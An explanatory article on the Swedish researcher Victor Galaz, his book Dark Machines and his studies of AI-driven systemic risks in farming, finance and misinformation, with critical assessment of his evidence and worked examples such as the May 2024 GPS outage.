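# Victor Galaz on AI, systemic risk and the living planet

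## Who Victor Galaz is and what he means by "dark machines"

Victor Galaz is a Swedish political scientist who studies risks that spread between societies, technologies and ecosystems. He works at the Stockholm Resilience Centre, a sustainability research centre at Stockholm University. His book *Dark Machines* (Routledge, 2024, copyright 2025) is about how artificial intelligence (AI), automation and other digital technologies affect the living planet. Galaz thinks the way companies and governments now develop these technologies is more likely to increase environmental and social risks than to reduce them.

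Galaz wrote the book to challenge technology companies, think tanks and policymakers that promote "AI for Good" and "AI for the Planet", believing smarter machines will help people deal with a worsening climate. In *New book* (2025), a Beijer Institute news item, he called such discussions "highly simplistic" and said they lacked a view of whole systems, neglected power and politics, and left out the living planet.

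### From connected crises to AI

In May 2026, the Centre's staff page, *Victor Galaz* (2008, updated since), listed Galaz as associate professor and director of the PhD programme. He was the Centre's deputy science director and then its deputy director between 2015 and 2023, and an undated profile from the Beijer Institute of Ecological Economics, *Victor Galaz*, still calls him deputy director. He also directs the Governance, Technology and Complexity programme at the Beijer Institute, which belongs to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences.

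His doctorate is in political science. When the Stockholm Resilience Centre profiled him in *Getting to grips with complexity* (2017), it described his starting point as the problem of how to govern a densely connected world in which people have become the main force changing the planet. He worked on early warning of epidemics, on geoengineering (large, deliberate interventions in the climate) and on the links between finance and climate tipping points. The Centre dates his book *Global Environmental Governance, Technology and Politics: The Anthropocene Gap* to 2014, while Routledge dates it to 2015. The Anthropocene is the scientist Paul Crutzen's name for the period in which human activity has significantly affected the Earth's climate and ecosystems.

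Galaz then turned to algorithms. In 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, he co-wrote *Biosphere Code: A Manifesto for Algorithms in the Environment*, and the online magazine Rethink credits him as a co-founder of the project. He says he saw the importance of AI at about that time, when people still spoke of algorithms and meant the software that steers machines or picks what users see on social media. In 2021 he and fourteen co-authors published "Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability" in the journal *Technology in Society*. He came to AI from studying crises that set off other crises, and he asks much the same questions about it as he did about pandemics and finance, including what it connects and who bears the losses when it goes wrong.

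### The vocabulary of resilience

Most of Galaz's terms come from ecology and Earth system science. The biosphere is all life on Earth and the ecosystems it forms, on which human societies depend. The Earth system is wider and includes the planet's climate, oceans, land, ice and life, seen as one interacting whole. His colleagues also speak of social-ecological systems. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Resilience dictionary*, Fikret Berkes and Carl Folke coined that term in 1998 to give people and nature equal weight. A fishery, for example, includes the boats, quotas and buyers as well as the fish and the water.

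Planetary boundaries are scientists' estimates of how far people can safely push the Earth system. An article by Galaz in The Solutions Journal lists nine processes with such limits: climate change, biodiversity loss, ozone depletion, ocean acidification, flows of nutrients such as nitrogen and phosphorus, land-use change, freshwater use, fine particles in the air, and "novel entities", which include synthetic chemicals. The Centre reports in *Explaining core concepts* (2015) that people have already crossed most of the boundaries.

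Resilience is the capacity of an ecosystem or society to absorb shocks, adapt and keep functioning. Many systems can settle into more than one state, and feedbacks hold them in whichever state they are in. In a clear shallow lake, light reaches the plants on the bottom, which hold down the mud and keep the water clear. If the water turns murky, the plants get no light and can't hold down the mud, so the water stays murky. A tipping point is the threshold between two such states. Once a system crosses it, feedbacks push it toward the new state, and removing the original pressure may not restore the old one, an effect ecologists call hysteresis.

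A system can cross the threshold in two ways. If its resilience is high, only a powerful shock will push it over, and *Setting up the physical principles of resilience in a model* (2026) gives storms, pest outbreaks, wars and broken supply chains as examples. Resilience can also erode slowly as habitat breaks up and species disappear. The system looks much as before until a shock it would once have absorbed pushes it over. Galaz worries about AI largely because it could contribute to this slow erosion. The book's back cover describes a choice between letting AI "accelerate the loss of resilience of people and our planet" and acting to redirect it.

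Slow change can reduce variety. Ecologists use the term "response diversity" to mean that species that do the same job in an ecosystem react differently to the same disturbance. If every pollinator in a valley is equally sensitive to drought, one dry summer can stop pollination altogether.

Systemic risk applies this thinking to technology. It arises from interactions among people, machines and the environment, and can spread through the whole system. If the irrigation software on one farm misreads a sensor and ruins a field of maize, the harm is direct and an engineer can repair the fault. But if ten thousand farms take planting advice from one service, it may lead them all to plant the same variety. Even if that advice was sound for each farm, a new plant disease could destroy the region's harvest, and food processors and lenders could then fail too, all without a bug in the software. This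 is called a cascading failure, in which a failure in one part of a connected system causes failures in others.

*Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, bases its working definition partly on the 2021 article. It defines systemic risks as large-scale harms to climate, biodiversity, freshwater and other Earth system processes that come less from the resources AI consumes than from its interactions with the society and ecosystems around it. A data centre's electricity use is therefore a direct impact, while oil extraction that a company can afford only because AI has cut its costs would be a systemic one. According to the study, the field has no established definition yet, and Galaz is less strict in conversation, where he lists both energy use and misinformation as harms of AI.

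### What makes the machines dark

"Dark machines" is Galaz's name for combinations of AI, simpler algorithms and digital services whose workings are hidden from the people they affect. He explained the term to David Miller, a former mayor of Toronto, in *Dark Machines*, a Cities 1.5 podcast episode about the book. He said he uses "machines" to cover the whole combination because people seldom deal with an AI system by itself. A mobile phone, for example, runs some AI, many simpler algorithms and an interface, and some products add a blockchain.

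Galaz gave three reasons for the word "dark". First, neural networks, the learning systems behind most current AI, are opaque, so it is hard to find out why they reach a particular decision. Second, companies keep the workings of their products secret, so outsiders cannot examine even the parts that could be understood. The third reason is "dark patterns", an existing term for interfaces that nudge people to use a service in ways that raise the company's profit at the expense of users' wellbeing.

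His example of commercial design is the row of emotional reactions that replaced a simple "like" button on social media. The reactions give users a better way to answer a friend's post, but they also give the company a record of what makes each user angry or sad, which is valuable to anyone who wants to predict behaviour. Users technically agreed to this by accepting the terms of service, but Galaz doubts that most know how companies collect, use or sell such data.

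"Dark" covers rather different problems here. Better research tools might make neural networks less opaque, and a disclosure law could deal with secrecy, but neither would stop dark patterns, which work in full view. Blockchains fit the word worst, because anyone can read the rules of a public cryptocurrency, and its energy use, though a real harm, isn't hidden. Galaz includes them to show that his subject is bigger than AI. The procedure by which a cryptocurrency's computers agree on a shared record is simple, yet it can use a great deal of energy. Galaz is open about the word "dark" being partly polemical. He wanted a contrast with talk of AI for good, which he found "quite naive".

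### The argument of the book

The first two of the book's ten chapters are an introduction and an account of the changing planet. The next six cover how machines see the world, the automation of nature, capital, cryptocurrency, misinformation and the use of data about emotions. The last two are about "algorithmic resistance" and "planetary responsible AI". The latter is Galaz's standard for AI, which adds climate and environmental effects to the usual demands for transparency, accountability and fairness.

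The main argument has four steps:

1. A few large technology companies steer AI, because building it takes so much computing power and skill.
2. They innovate where they expect to grow. Some useful projects come of this, most of them small and local: better wildlife monitoring in one place, smoother traffic in one city.
3. The same incentives lead to harm on a much bigger scale. Fossil fuel companies use AI and cloud services to become more profitable and extract more. The AI industry takes more energy, water and land, misinformation becomes cheap to mass-produce, and automated decisions in welfare and policing harm women and minorities.
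4. Since the systems are opaque, citizens have trouble seeing what is wrong and correcting it.

Galaz concludes that it is "not only naive, but also dangerous" to expect the climate crisis and technological change to work together for the good of people and planet. This is more modest than the list above it. He denies that things will turn out well by themselves, but he doesn't rule out that people could make them turn out well. His wording about the harms also shifts. When stating his thesis, he says AI and its associated technologies "may lead to" discrimination, inequality and misinformation, but in conversation with Miller he said "we will see" these harms.

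The claim about who steers AI is the easiest to defend, and some of the evidence comes from Galaz's own work. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues, 2025) assessed AI as a research tool for sustainability science. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, paid for the workshop, travel, research assistance and layout, and it employs two of the contributors. Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm, financially supports Galaz and three others. Galaz and his colleagues disclose all of this. He told Miller that everyone in his field talks about the need for computing power and that the technology sector sets the direction. Google's involvement fits that description, though it does not show that Google shaped the findings.

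He also places the companies in the Global North, which is only partly right. In a review of more than 8,500 studies on AI and sustainability, Galaz and colleagues counted how often each country came up, either in the text or as the home of a leading author. The count was 2,548 for the United States and 2,286 for China, compared with 438 for Italy and zero for Niger. These are research papers, not commercial products, but the counts suggest that American and European firms aren't the only ones leading AI development.

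Calling the benefits "small and local" understates them. Microsoft's Aurora, which Galaz's co-authors describe in the same report, was trained on more than a million hours of global weather and climate data. It forecasts air quality, ocean waves and tropical cyclone paths with far less computing than traditional methods. It is a global tool, built by the kind of company that, on Galaz's argument, should be working on other things. In his defence, better cyclone forecasts help people adapt to climate change but don't in themselves cut emissions.

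The argument depends on a comparison of scale, and the evidence for it is uneven. It is strongest for discrimination, where Galaz points to many studies by other researchers, mainly from the United States and Britain, of biased predictions in policing and welfare. On misinformation, he granted that generative AI had not yet had a big impact on public opinion, but called it a growing risk. On fossil fuels, he gave Miller a mechanism but no figure. The mechanism is plausible, since cheaper extraction makes more of a reserve worth extracting. But to say that the harm outweighs the good, one needs some idea of how much more oil and gas is extracted and how much of that increase is due to AI.

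Opacity matters less than the incentives, despite the title. Galaz takes the rise in emissions from the technology companies' own figures, and people who live near a planned data centre can see it but lack the power to change the plan. Opacity matters more where software ranks a news feed or helps to decide on a welfare claim, because the person affected may never learn why the decision went against them.

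### Whether AI helps the climate on balance

In the 2025 report's chapter on risks, Samuel Segun, Galaz and Maria Schewenius write that AI's long-run effect on emissions is contested. Some analysts see a potential net benefit for the climate, provided that targeted investment and supportive climate policies accompany the technology. They compare the emissions that AI helps to avoid, for instance in a power grid, with those it causes. Others reply that secondary and rebound effects will offset some or all of the avoided emissions.

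The rebound effect is the rise in consumption that follows when efficiency makes something cheaper. If an efficiency gain halves the energy a task needs and people do the same number of tasks, energy use falls to 50% of its original level. If the lower cost leads them to do 50% more tasks, energy use falls only to 75%, so half of the expected saving is lost. If they do two and a half times as many, it rises to 125%. Economists call this last case, in which total resource use goes up, the Jevons paradox. In the simplest model, where the price falls in proportion to the energy needed, the outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly use responds to price. Total consumption rises if the elasticity is above one and falls if it is below one.

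AI can cause this in two ways. Cheaper computing encourages people to use more of it, and when AI makes another activity cheaper, such as freight, people may buy more of that too. The extra oil in Galaz's fossil fuel example is a similar secondary effect, and it is easy to leave out of an account of AI's benefits.

A rebound does not necessarily refute the optimists. A 50% rebound still leaves half the saving, and a binding cap on emissions would hold the total down however cheap the activity became. To show net harm, the critics would need rebound and secondary effects large enough to cancel the whole gain, and Segun, Galaz and Schewenius say only that such effects "could" lead to growing harm. The optimists, though, expect a net benefit provided that governments invest and legislate, which comes close to Galaz's own conclusion that the benefits will not arrive unaided. Galaz has a strong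 case against the belief in automatic benefits. His case would be much weaker if he held that AI must leave the climate worse off, but his statements since the book suggest that he does not. In May 2025 he told the Stockholm Resilience Centre (2025) that responsible uses of AI "offer intriguing opportunities" to sustainability science and could be a powerful tool for industries and communities, but that the benefits would not come without more transparency, oversight and regulation.

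*AI for a Planet Under Pressure* is even more positive about AI. Galaz and colleagues call AI in sustainability research "an opportunity the world cannot afford to miss", which is surprising after *Dark Machines*. The report doesn't flatly contradict the book, because it deals with AI as a research method, while most of the book deals with AI as an industry. Still, readers may want to keep in mind that Google DeepMind helped pay for the report, the more positive of the two.

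### Reception

The fullest public response to the book comes from Daniel Pargman, who moderated a conversation with Galaz in March 2025 for Digital Futures, a research centre at the KTH technical university. In a blog post, *Sustainability and AI*, Pargman (2025) liked that the book starts with the state of the planet and only then turns to what AI is doing to it, and he called it a "sustainability-first book about AI". He shares much of its gloom, writing that there are good examples of AI in use but many more in which it serves society's current, unsustainable goals. He adds that opaque, black-box models lower the chances of democratic control.

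He found the definition of AI "broad and fuzzy" and would prefer to call the subject "computing (including AI)". Galaz defines it broadly because, as he told Miller, the systems come mixed together in real life. That is a fair reason to study them together, but it makes it harder to tell what caused a particular harm. If a news feed spreads falsehoods, the cause may be a neural network, a much simpler rule that favours whatever gets reactions, or the advertising business that both serve, and each would need a different remedy. Evidence about cryptocurrency mining is also of little use for understanding language models.

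Pargman hosted an event with the author, and a blog post is not a scholarly review. By December 2026, two years after publication, no academic journal appeared to have reviewed the book.

Galaz also appears to have said nothing in public about whether people could lose control of advanced AI systems or whether such systems could cause human extinction, two dangers that dominate much other writing on AI risk. He does not raise either with Miller, and no statement of his on them has turned up elsewhere, though he also writes for the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet*. Seth Baum, one of his co-authors on the 2021 article, works on catastrophic risks at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI). GCRI's *Artificial Intelligence, Systemic Risks, and Sustainability* presents the article as an extension of the institute's own work on AI and on comparing different risks.

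## How AI in farming, forestry and fishing could create systemic risks

In the 2021 article "Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability", Galaz and his co-authors, who included engineers, information scientists and agricultural researchers, applied the idea of systemic risk to farming, forestry and fishing. They asked where AI was spreading in these industries and what could go wrong as people, machines and ecosystems became more closely connected. They left out AI's energy use because other researchers had already studied it, and they also left out the ways AI might help with climate change. With that scope, the article can identify risks but can't settle whether AI does more harm than good.

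*Machine intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (Galaz, Centeno and colleagues, 2021), a discussion paper that preceded the article, listed five risks: biased algorithms, unequal access to the technology, cascading failures, misinformation, and trade-offs between efficiency and resilience. The article, published in November 2021, kept all of these except misinformation. The figures below are from the discussion paper unless another source is named, and the article's figures may differ a little. For instance, the discussion paper's investment records end in 2019, while GCRI gives the article's period as 2007 to 2020.

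### Where the technology is spreading

Between July 2018 and February 2020, the researchers ran about 2,000 web searches in English for companies in these industries. They added names from industry reports, partly to make up for searching in only one language. They found 424 organisations, then dropped 48 that didn't fit, such as universities, and 37 they couldn't reach by email. That left 339 companies: 275 in farming, 53 in fish farming and other marine industries, and 11 in forestry.

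They found funding records for only 177 of the 339 companies. According to GCRI, investors put in $8.5 billion in all, most of it in agriculture. The United States had by far the most companies, but China had almost three and a half times as much investment. The English-language searches may have missed Chinese companies, and the missing funding records make the national totals rough. Investment is also a poor measure of how widely the technology is used, since a well-funded company may have few customers.

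The researchers surveyed all 339 companies about how they deal with data and bias, but only 32 replied, and nine of those declined to take part. The researchers then checked the companies' websites and found that 46, or 14%, had published any data principles, policies or practices. That figure overstates how much the companies disclose, because 44 of the 46 had only a privacy policy about users' personal data. A farmer couldn't learn from such a policy whose fields supplied the data behind a planting recommendation. Of the other two, one had signed a set of data principles and one had published its data practices. Outsiders can evidently learn very little about these products, but these figures don't show how many of the products are biased.

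Galaz and colleagues also counted keywords in 186 documents on AI principles, most of them from a database kept by the British foundation Nesta. Words such as "transparency" and "accountability" appeared far more often than words about climate, wildlife or the oceans. A word count is a crude measure, and the researchers accept that general principles on bias and transparency cover some of their concerns.

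### When a model moves to a different farm

Farm software can give bad advice even when its code has no bugs. Galaz and colleagues use the term "training data bias" for errors that come from poor, limited or unrepresentative data. "Transfer context bias" can occur when someone takes a model that works well in one setting and uses it in another. "Interpretation bias" occurs when the user misreads the results of a sound model. For example, many farmers use precision equipment to apply extra nitrogen to the weakest parts of rain-fed fields, hoping for a bigger crop, when they should apply less there.

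Suppose a company trains a fertiliser model on large maize farms with deep soil and years of sensor readings, where the harvest keeps rising until the farmer has applied 180 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare. A charity then builds the model into a phone app for smallholders. One of them has two hectares of phosphorus-poor soil, where maize stops responding to nitrogen at 60 kilograms per hectare. If she follows the app's advice, she buys 240 kilograms more nitrogen than her maize can use, and much of it washes into the nearest stream. The company's own tests wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model still works on the farms it was trained on.

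A bank might use the same model to forecast harvests and decide on loans. It could then refuse credit to a farmer who grows beans between rows of maize, because the model counts only the maize. This would be an allocative harm, which occurs when a system withholds resources or opportunities from some people or groups.

The discussion paper gives one real case, from forestry, of models being transferred to a new setting. Models developed in Australia to monitor forests and the carbon they store caused controversy in Indonesia, which the researchers tentatively attribute partly to the change of setting. They add that a model can also become outdated in the place where it was developed, because climate change may alter conditions there.

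*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), the German expert assessment mentioned earlier, describes the harm in farming as a hypothesis. It has firmer examples from waste sorting. One specialist said in an interview that a model trained at one recycling facility had failed at another nearby, and a second said their company had given up trying to build one model for every kind of waste. These are only two interviews about a different industry, but they show that the mechanism is real. Farmers may find such failures harder to catch, because a sorting plant can check its output the same day, while a farmer may have to wait for the harvest.

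### Why automation pays best on large farms

Much farm technology costs about the same whatever the size of the farm. A $15,000 guidance system would cost $7.50 an acre on a 2,000-acre farm and $150 an acre on a 100-acre farm. A machine that replaces a driver also saves more hours on a bigger farm, and one set of instructions covers more ground when the fields are uniform. Galaz told Miller on Cities 1.5 that automation makes economic sense on very large farms, preferably monocultures, which grow a single crop. He expects it to lead to still larger farms and to push out small family farms and perhaps migrant workers.

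Giving everyone access wouldn't fully solve this. Galaz and colleagues point out that suppliers of seed, chemicals and machinery increasingly see themselves as data companies. A supplier that knows a farm's yields and costs can work out how much the farmer would pay, and set its prices or contracts accordingly.

American figures are consistent with the argument about farm size. The US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service found that 70% of large crop farms and 52% of midsize ones used automatic steering in 2023. Agriculture Dive, a trade news site, reported a figure of 9% for small farms. But these figures don't show that the technology makes farms grow, because large farms may have been able to afford it first.

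Cost can't fully explain why larger farms are ahead in using chatbots, because a subscription costs the same on any farm and some chatbots are free. In a US survey by the marketing firm MorganMyers, which the Little Apple Post reported in *Survey* (2026), 75% of farmers and ranchers had used tools such as ChatGPT, and smaller farms were less likely to use them in their daily work. Survey results also vary a lot with the question asked. Burnette (2026), in *AI Use Grows Among Farmers, but Trust Remains Low*, reports that only 23% of North American farmers use generative AI for farm tasks.

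Farm technology does not always spread. CropWatch's *Technology Use on Nebraska Farms in 2025* (2025) reports that the share of Nebraska farms using precision methods fell from 55% in 2023 to 41% in 2025. These surveys are all North American, so they leave out smallholders in poorer countries, who Galaz and his co-authors think are most likely to miss the benefits.

As a counterexample, Galaz told Miller that he knows of projects in which developers build AI with local farmers, using open data and open platforms, to support what the farmers want to do with their land. These projects should also have less transfer bias, because the data come from the farms that will use the model. Two of his co-authors, Daniel Jiménez and Brian King, worked on data for CGIAR, an international agricultural research network. The discussion paper cites Jiménez's work on fitting crop management to local conditions.

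But Galaz doubts that these projects can match the scale of mergers between big agriculture and big technology companies, some of which have government support, though he gave no figures for either. He thinks the outcome depends on how governments design their innovation policies. When Miller asked about jobs, poverty and inequality in general, Galaz said it was "a little bit too early to say".

### How a fault could spread between farms

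The American sociologist Charles Perrow used the term "normal accident" for a failure that grows out of the ordinary workings of a complex system. He thought such accidents were bound to happen eventually in systems where parts interact in unforeseen ways and events move too quickly for anyone to intervene. Galaz and colleagues apply this idea to networks of connected farms. Even if every farmer manages their own equipment well, a problem can start in the links between farms and grow as it spreads.

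In a hypothetical case, 400 vegetable farms share an irrigation service. One night a weather station changes the way it records missing data, and the service treats the gap as a week without rain, although it has just rained heavily. The service waters all 400 farms, which draw on the same reservoir. When the level drops, the water authority's software cuts every farm's allowance for the following week, which turns out to be hot. Crops that stood in water on Monday are dry by the next Friday, and the harvest is small and late. The packing plant loses money because it hired workers and lorries based on the service's harvest forecast, and some growers miss a loan payment, even though each piece of software did what it was programmed to do.

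Many things could stop this chain, such as a farmer noticing the wet soil, the authority keeping a reserve, or the packing plant buying from another region. Automation makes a cascade more likely when it removes such safeguards, for example when nobody walks the fields any more. GCRI adds that AI concentrates environmental analysis in a few companies, which gives a small fault more ways to spread.

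An attacker could also start the chain on purpose. Farm sensors often send their data to remote servers for analysis, and a thief or saboteur can break in at several points. The discussion paper's real-world example is a Monsanto employee whom US prosecutors charged with economic espionage in 2019, after airport officers found he was carrying copies of the company's "Nutrient Optimizer" software. That case was about theft, and nothing spread from one farm to another. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Increased use of AI can create new sustainability risks* (2021) gives a better example, the cyberattacks that shut down numerous American meat plants that year, though the Centre doesn't suggest that AI was involved.

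*Investigating The Implications of Cyberattacks Against Precision Agricultural Equipment* (2025) describes a simulated attack on a hypothetical maize field in Nebraska. In one scenario, the attacker changes where the equipment puts the fertiliser but hardly changes the total, which rises by 24 pounds to 11,093. The field produces 1,740 fewer bushels, a loss of about 10%. A farmer who checked only the amount of fertiliser used would probably notice nothing. The simulation covers only one field, so it can't show whether the damage would spread.

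### The solar storm of May 2024

A real outage tests the argument better, although it isn't one of Galaz's own examples. On 10 May 2024, while Midwestern farmers were planting maize, a solar storm disturbed the upper atmosphere and distorted GPS signals across the United States. Live Science's *May 2024 solar storm cost $500 million in damages to farmers* (2025) reports errors of up to 70 metres in the central states. The worst disruption lasted about six hours, and smaller ones continued for up to two days.

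Terry Griffin, an agricultural economist at Kansas State University, told Live Science that about 70% of planted acres in the United States rely on GPS guidance. Planters used to have physical markers that showed the driver where the next row should go. Once GPS made the markers unnecessary, manufacturers built wider planters, which are very hard to steer by eye.

During the last major solar storm, in 2003, fewer than 10% of industrial farm machines relied on GPS, according to MPR News' *Gannon solar storm cost corn growers a billion dollars* (2026). By 2024, one Minnesota farmer's tractor had no manual setting for planting. Government forecasters had warned airlines and power companies about the 2024 storm but didn't know that farmers were at risk, and many farmers thought their own machines had broken down. This is close to what Galaz and his co-authors fear, because a technology that made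 each farm more efficient had also given thousands of farms the same weakness, and hardly anyone had noticed.

The cost is uncertain, because the estimates come from models and nobody measured the missing harvest. Griffin, in *SpaceWx Economics*, a conference poster, assumes a four-hour outage. A planter 40 feet wide covers 21.2 acres an hour, and in Illinois an acre planted three weeks late yields about 48.7 fewer bushels. At $4 a bushel, the loss per farm is:

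21.2 acres × 4 hours × 48.7 bushels × $4 ≈ $16,500

Griffin's total for the vulnerable farms in 12 states is $1.7 billion. If the farmers plant the lost acres after one week instead of three, it drops to $282 million, and with smaller planters and fewer vulnerable farms it could be as low as $70 million. Griffin (2025) gives a different range in the abstract for the same poster, from $53 million to $1.29 billion. The highest of these figures is only about 2% of the value of that year's American maize crop.

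The harm from the outage depended partly on the luck of its timing, and it was smaller where farmers could still work manually. Griffin told Farm Progress (2024) that if the storm had come in January, "no one would have cared" as far as agriculture was concerned. Michigan Farm News' *Will the May 10 GPS outage affect farm profitability?* reports that some farmers kept going by sight and with row markers.

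Thousands of farms had trouble at the same time during the storm because they depended on the same satellites. The trouble didn't cascade from one farm to the next, and these accounts don't mention lenders failing or food running short. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) count this kind of shared failure as systemic when everyone depends on the same AI model. Galaz and his co-authors define systemic risk by how disruption spreads from one part of a system to another, so the storm only partly fits their definition.

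AI wasn't the cause either, since a tractor can follow a satellite signal without machine learning. In *Powerful solar storms are a nightmare for farmers*, Griffin says developers are using AI and machine vision to make the next generation of equipment less vulnerable to GPS outages. But if most tractors used the same vision software, they would share a new weakness.

For now the old one remains. Experts told MPR News that there had been no widespread upgrades since 2024. Another severe storm, in November 2025, caused errors of more than 10 metres, enough to disrupt precision farming, as Crowe (2026) notes in *A Severe Geomagnetic Storm's Extensive Disruption of GPS*. Griffin expects more, according to Klaudt (2025), in *Could last year's Gannon space storm and GNSS outage impact farmers again?*

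### How higher yields can weaken an ecosystem

The trade-off between efficiency and resilience comes from Galaz's background in resilience research. Ecologists have long argued that managing an ecosystem to maximise one product tends to weaken it over time. A field of maize also depends on organisms that nobody sells, including those that break down dead plants, eat pests and pollinate nearby crops. As they decline, the field loses resilience, though the yield may stay high for years if the farmer compensates with fertiliser and pesticide.

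Suppose a wheat farm has hedges on 3% of its land, and beetles from the hedges eat the aphids that attack the wheat. Software that maximises yield recommends ploughing up the hedges, which adds about 3% to each harvest. But one year in ten, a serious aphid outbreak destroys 40% of the harvest instead of the 5% it would have destroyed with the hedges in place. Over ten years, the farm gains about 30% of a normal harvest from the extra land and loses an extra 35% to the aphids. The advice looks right in nine years out of ten, and if the software only has data from those years, it can't detect the mistake. Even if the farmer replants the hedges, the beetles will take time to return.

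A developer could avoid this by putting a value on the hedges and having the software maximise income over ten years instead of this year's wheat. Galaz and colleagues agree that using resources efficiently is not dangerous in itself, and they expect the same tools to reduce waste. The danger comes from what people set the software to maximise, and a farmer with a loan to repay may well care most about this year's crop.

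Farmers were replacing varied landscapes with single crops long before AI. The researchers claim that AI could speed this up because, if automation is most profitable on large, uniform farms, owners who invest in it have a reason to make their farms larger and more uniform. When small farms disappear, knowledge that families have built up over generations may disappear too, such as which corner of a field floods in spring. This kind of knowledge is hard to turn into data.

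There is good evidence that simplified landscapes lose species and that large farms adopt more of the technology, but none that adopting AI has made any landscape simpler. To find out, researchers would have to compare the crops and wildlife on similar farms with and without the technology over several years. Galaz and his co-authors don't claim to have done this, and they call many of the risks they describe "tentative, and difficult to quantify with precision".

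The case is even weaker for forestry and fishing. A single-species tree plantation could become fragile in the same way as a wheat field. The discussion paper notes that small-scale fisheries and coastal communities employ about 37 million people and small forestry businesses about 41 million, but it says only that they "may face similar challenges". Its market survey found just 11 forestry companies.

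## How AI could act through financial markets and climate misinformation

Farm machinery acts directly on soil and water. Galaz also studies how digital systems can affect the planet less directly, by influencing where money goes and what people believe. These effects depend on human decisions, so it is harder to tell how much difference the technology makes. Some of his research on finance is not about algorithms.

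### Who owns the companies in the forests

In *Finance and the Earth system*, Galaz, Crona and colleagues (2018) asked whether a small group of investors owns shares in the companies that are changing the Amazon and the boreal forests of Canada and Russia. They chose these forests because both may have tipping points. If people clear enough of the Amazon, much of the rest could turn into savanna. Boreal forests affect the climate by storing carbon and by changing how much sunlight the land reflects.

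The researchers traced the main causes of land-use change in each forest to beef and soy in Brazil, and to wood, pulp and paper in Canada and Russia. They picked the largest companies in each industry by market share, 29 in all, and looked up their shareholders in Orbis, a company database. Then they listed the investors that owned shares in at least one company in every region and industry.

Sixteen investors qualified, 11 of them American. BlackRock, Vanguard and Norway's state pension fund each owned shares in 18 of the 29 companies. BlackRock's shares were worth about $8.1 billion, Vanguard's $6.9 billion and Norway's $2.2 billion. Galaz and his co-authors call the 16 investors "Financial Giants". They also counted the companies in which these investors together held more than 10% of the shares, a level at which shareholders count as insiders in American practice. The "Big Three" in the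 table are BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street.

| Forest | Companies studied | Big Three hold over 10% | All 16 hold over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Canadian boreal | 16 | 2 | 5 |
| Russian boreal | 5 | 3 | 3 |

This is good evidence of who owns the companies, apart from seven private ones whose owners the researchers couldn't identify, but weaker evidence of who finances deforestation. The researchers chose companies for their size without checking their environmental records, and several had policies against deforestation. Also, when a fund buys existing shares, the money goes to the previous shareholder, not the company.

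The study has no data on AI. The nearest thing to an algorithm in it is the index fund, which follows a fixed rule to buy every company in a market index. Such a fund will own shares in a beef producer for as long as the producer stays in the index, regardless of what happens to the forest. This investment is automated, but the rule is simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. To show that AI makes things worse, researchers would have to compare how funds with and without it invest in such companies and vote their shares.

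### Whether investors with small stakes can change a company

Shareholders can vote, talk to managers, or sell their shares. Galaz and colleagues think the 16 investors "punch below their weight" and give some of the reasons. BlackRock's $8 billion was only about 0.16% of the $5.1 trillion it managed (the paper gives less than 0.01%, which doesn't match its own figures). A fund that follows an index also has little reason to spend money on improving one company.

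Investors also face a free-rider problem. Suppose a campaign to change a company's forest policy costs $1 million and would raise the company's value by $10 million. An investor with 5% of the shares would gain $500,000, so it would lose money by paying for the campaign alone. The other shareholders would get most of the benefit without paying.

The 16 investors would have more power if they voted together, since their combined stake would be the largest in seven of the 29 companies. But they still couldn't outvote a majority owner. The researchers treat concentrated ownership as a sign that shareholders have influence, and measure concentration by squaring each shareholder's percentage and adding the squares. The Russian company Sistema scores 5,265, which is only possible if one shareholder owns more than half of it. JBS, the Brazilian beef producer, scores 4,938, so its largest shareholder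 must own at least 49%. These scores suggest that one dominant owner has the influence at each company, and the index funds have little.

The study cites 2017 work by Jan Fichtner and colleagues, who found that the Big Three were starting to coordinate votes across their funds and tended to vote against environmental and social proposals from activist shareholders. These findings give reason to doubt that large investors will protect the forests once they notice their power.

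In the University of Groningen's *Financial giants can have a pivotal role for climate stability*, co-author Bert Scholtens says selling shares can hurt a company's reputation and may affect its cost of raising money from shareholders. But somebody else has to buy the shares, and the new owner may care less about forests.

Banks may have more influence than shareholders over some of these companies. Debt made up 73.7% of the capital of the Brazilian beef companies, compared with an average of 40.1% for food processors in emerging markets. A lender can write environmental conditions into a loan and declare a default if the company breaks them. Galaz and his co-authors concentrated on shares, partly because banks disclose little about their loans, and may have missed some of the most useful ways to influence these companies.

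The investors have their own reason to care. GEDB's companion report, *Sleeping Financial Giants*, calls the tipping points a systemic risk to the global financial system, because large releases of carbon from the forests would make the climate much harder to stabilise. But the loss would be shared, so the free-rider problem applies here as well.

### Trading faster than people can react

*Superconnected, Complex and Ultrafast* (Galaz and Pierre, 2017) deals more directly with automation. It examines algorithmic trading, in which software places orders with very little human involvement. By the early estimates the paper cites, algorithmic trading grew from almost nothing in the mid-1990s to as much as 70% of American trading volume. In 2011 one firm developed a chip that could help execute a trade in 740 nanoseconds, far too fast for anyone to step in.

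They call this problem "hyperfunctionality", a term from medicine. An overactive gland may be doing its normal job, but the excess hormone harms other organs. Similarly, trading software can do what its owners want and still disrupt the wider economy, because it acts much faster than the regulators and businesses that have to deal with the results.

In the "flash crash" of 2010, American share indices fell by more than 5% and rebounded, all within about half an hour. In April 2013 someone hijacked the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of an attack on the White House. Automated selling apparently followed, and the companies in the S&P 500 index briefly lost $121 billion in value.

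Both markets recovered quickly, and neither event is known to have harmed an ecosystem. Algorithmic trading is more likely to affect land through futures markets, where traders agree today on a price for wheat or cocoa they will deliver later. Galaz and Pierre report concerns that algorithms make these prices swing too much. If the price of cocoa doubles, a farmer may clear forest to plant more trees, and the forest won't return when the price falls. But cocoa trees take years to bear fruit, so few farmers would do this because of a half-hour spike. Algorithms would have to distort prices for months, and Galaz and Pierre don't show that they do. They also accept that algorithmic trading may lower transaction costs and even make prices steadier.

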